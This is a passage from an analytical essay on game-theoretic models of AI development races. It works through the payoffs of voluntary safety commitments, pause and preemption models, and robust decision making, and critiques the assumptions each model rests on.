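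An Unsafe hub also attracts imitators, but they reduce its earnings. It earns 1,224 once all 40 neighbours have copied it, compared with 2,040 for a Safe hub whose neighbours have all done the same.

When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of links, the results were nearly the same as on the grid. The advice therefore depends on what a link represents. A company with forty links earns more if each link is a separate market, but not if the links are forty rivals in one market, in which case the argument for lighter regulation fails.

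Cimpeanu and colleagues also made the best-connected developers permanently Safe. In short races inside the band, converting a few hubs greatly reduced Unsafe behaviour. In very long races, a single Safe hub among a thousand developers was usually enough to make everyone Safe, even at settings where the group would have earned more by taking risks. These results are weak evidence for regulating only the largest companies, though that may still be good policy. Hubs are influential in the model because hundreds of small developers imitate them, but only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI.

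### Voluntary commitments

A regulator who cannot measure s or p might let developers choose whether to commit to safety. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this option. Each pair of developers can agree to be Safe before they race. If one breaks the agreement, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that never agreed can be Unsafe without penalty.

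In the simulations, this led to roughly the right behaviour at every level of risk. Developers who openly refused to commit did best when the risk was low, and Safe developers did best when it was high. Across much of the range in between, the most successful strategy was to commit, punish cheats and be Unsafe towards anyone who refused to commit. Punishing all Unsafe behaviour suppressed it even at low risk, when such behaviour benefited the group.

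Two committed developers earn 1 each. If either refuses to commit, both are Unsafe and each earns (1 − p)s, so a developer can't refuse and then take the whole prize by racing against a Safe rival. If we ignore the small cost of making an agreement, committing is better whenever 1 exceeds (1 − p)s. Safety is better for the group under the same condition, so the band in which regulation was needed disappears, and nobody has to estimate s or p.

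The scheme depends on punishment that hurts the cheat more than the punisher. With s = 1.5, Han and colleagues' efficient punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. In their inefficient version, the punisher stops completely, and some developers make false promises. The agreement must also be binding. A company that can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, has not made a binding commitment.

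If a disaster would also harm outsiders, the gap between what developers choose and what is best for society returns, because developers consider only their own payoffs when deciding whether to commit. If s is 3 and that harm equals the prize, society is better off with safety at any risk above 0.33, but the developers won't commit until the risk reaches 0.67.

### Three models of slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Three recent models address whether competitors would ever slow down out of self-interest, and their results differ on whether a worse disaster would persuade companies to do so.

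*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily in the background. Whenever the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. Better technology raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and a rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a rate of 40 per cent a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the disaster rate is constant above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the following results.

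| Disaster rate above the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain a safe pace |
| 5% to 25% a year | Both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria |
| Above 25% a year | Keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium, and unconditional racing is not |

If safety advances at 80 per cent of full speed, the boundaries fall to 2 and 10 per cent. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as does a more dangerous technology. But the model assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, and this is the assumption to test. If safety researchers need to study the newest systems, a pause slows them too, and a firm that waits above the threshold may stay in danger for much longer.

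*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing never causes one. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C if there is a catastrophe. The paper's formulas give two critical values of C. Above the lower value, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses. Above the higher value, it prefers to pause even if the other races. The table is for two equally capable states in a race where the loser gets nothing.

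| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 15% risk, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 30% risk, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.6 | C above 21.3 |
| 30% risk, σ = 0.1, but racing gives no more speed than in the first row | C above 0.3 | C above 3.1 |

Surprisingly, doubling the risk in the third row makes a state much less willing to pause alone. This happens because one number in the model sets both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains, so a more dangerous race is also a faster one. When I separate the two in the last row, the higher risk makes a state more willing to pause alone. Anyone who uses the model to advise on a unilateral pause should first find out how closely danger and speed are linked in reality.

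The "moratorium" is also milder than its name suggests, since a state that pauses can still win the race and collect the full prize. The paper cites open letters, polls and new safety institutes as evidence that governments see a growing cost in losing control. These may show that C is rising, but not whether it is above 1.6, let alone 8.9.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Suppose a player gives up 1 to deploy an advanced AI and has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 because the AI works safely. Otherwise both players lose 100. The player that deploys first expects 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, while the player that lets its rival go first expects −20. Both would rather deploy, even though they expect a loss from doing so. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead, the figures are −193 and −200, and deploying is still better by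 7. The size of the disaster cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the disaster gets worse.

The cancellation requires the rival to deploy if the first player holds back. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. Waiting is then worth −20q, so deploying is better only if q is above 0.65. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000, q has to be above 0.965. The worse disaster now deters deployment, because holding back might prevent it. Tan argues in defence that rivals accelerate by default once a race has begun. That may be true, but the algebra can't support this claim because it assumes it.

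Tan derives two remedies from the same comparison. One guarantees the loser a share of the prize, 49 per cent in this example. The other makes whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the disaster's cost to one player. That liability is 200 here, twenty times what the AI is worth. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral for a global catastrophe and recommends liability mainly for smaller disasters.

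| Model | Effect of a worse disaster | Assumption to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | A higher disaster rate favours restraint | Safety research advances at a fixed rate |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | A higher cost favours pausing | Each state decides once, and a pausing state can still win |
| Tan | None on the decision to deploy | The rival will deploy anyway |

### Choosing a policy without choosing a model

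Governments often have to act before anyone has settled such questions. In 1993, Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed exploratory modelling for that situation. The analyst runs many versions of a model with different assumptions and looks for patterns in the results, rather than treating one model as a substitute for the real system. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed this into robust decision making, which seeks a policy that does tolerably well across many possible futures. Water planners in the American West have used it because they could not agree on how much rain to expect.

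The short race can illustrate this test, with the setback risk fixed at 50 per cent, s set to 1.5 or 3, and the harm to outsiders either zero or equal to the prize. Each cell gives the value to society per round, where 1 is the value when everybody is Safe.

| Future | No rule | Require safety | Voluntary commitments with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1.5, no outside harm | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| s = 3, no outside harm | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
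| s = 1.5, outside harm equal to the prize | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s = 3, outside harm equal to the prize | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **1** | **0.5** | **1** |

Regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. Voluntary commitments are at least as good as the alternatives in three of the four futures, but they fail badly in the last one. A safety requirement has a regret of at most 0.5 in every future, so a cautious government might prefer it.

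The analyst then looks at where each policy fails and tries to repair it. Commitments fail when developers ignore harm to outsiders, so the obvious repair is to make developers liable for it. If they could always pay, commitments combined with liability would give the best result in all four futures. But a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth, so the analyst has to add futures in which the developer goes bankrupt and run the comparison again.

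This method's results depend on which futures the analyst includes. In the same table, if outside harm can be at most a fifth of the prize, the largest regret is 0.4 with no rule, 0.5 with a safety requirement and zero with voluntary commitments. That change to the list of futures moves the safety requirement from best to worst. Robust decision making makes such choices visible but can't ensure they are correct. It also doesn't protect against a mistake that every version of the model shares. For instance, all four futures here use payoffs per round. If the analyst counts the prize per race instead, requiring safety is never worse than the alternatives.

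### Models that influence the race they describe

Publishing a model of an AI race may change how developers and governments behave, because they may read the results. The journal version of Han and colleagues' paper cites the Thomas theorem, a principle in sociology that a belief can become real through its consequences. For example, if companies believe they are in a race, they may cut corners and so create one.

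Suppose that two equally capable states in the moratorium game face a 15 per cent risk, with σ at 0.1 and a catastrophe cost of 5. Each expects 0.5 if both pause and −0.325 if both race. Each prefers to do whatever the other does, and with these payoffs a state will race only if it thinks the other is more than 80 per cent likely to race. A report that convinced both governments that the other was certain to race would bring about the worse outcome, and its prediction would then look correct. Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway could have this effect if the players came to believe it.

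A frightening forecast can also look wrong because it led people to take precautions that prevented the disaster, as with CovidSim's forecast of deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic. So when the players have read a model, whether its predictions come true is not straightforward evidence about the model.

Members of Han's team write in their article for The Conversation that reluctance to regulate AI "may actually be justified", because regulation may stifle innovation. If legislators took that advice, they could not observe how developers behave under regulation, and they would need that evidence to check whether the advice was right.

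Before publishing a race model, researchers could measure its influence on readers. They could give randomly chosen officials or managers a summary of the model, give others a neutral description of the same industry, and ask both groups how likely a rival is to cut corners and how they would respond. If the summary changed the answers, the researchers would know that publishing the model could affect the race. They could then report every equilibrium the model allows, including those in which the players hold back.
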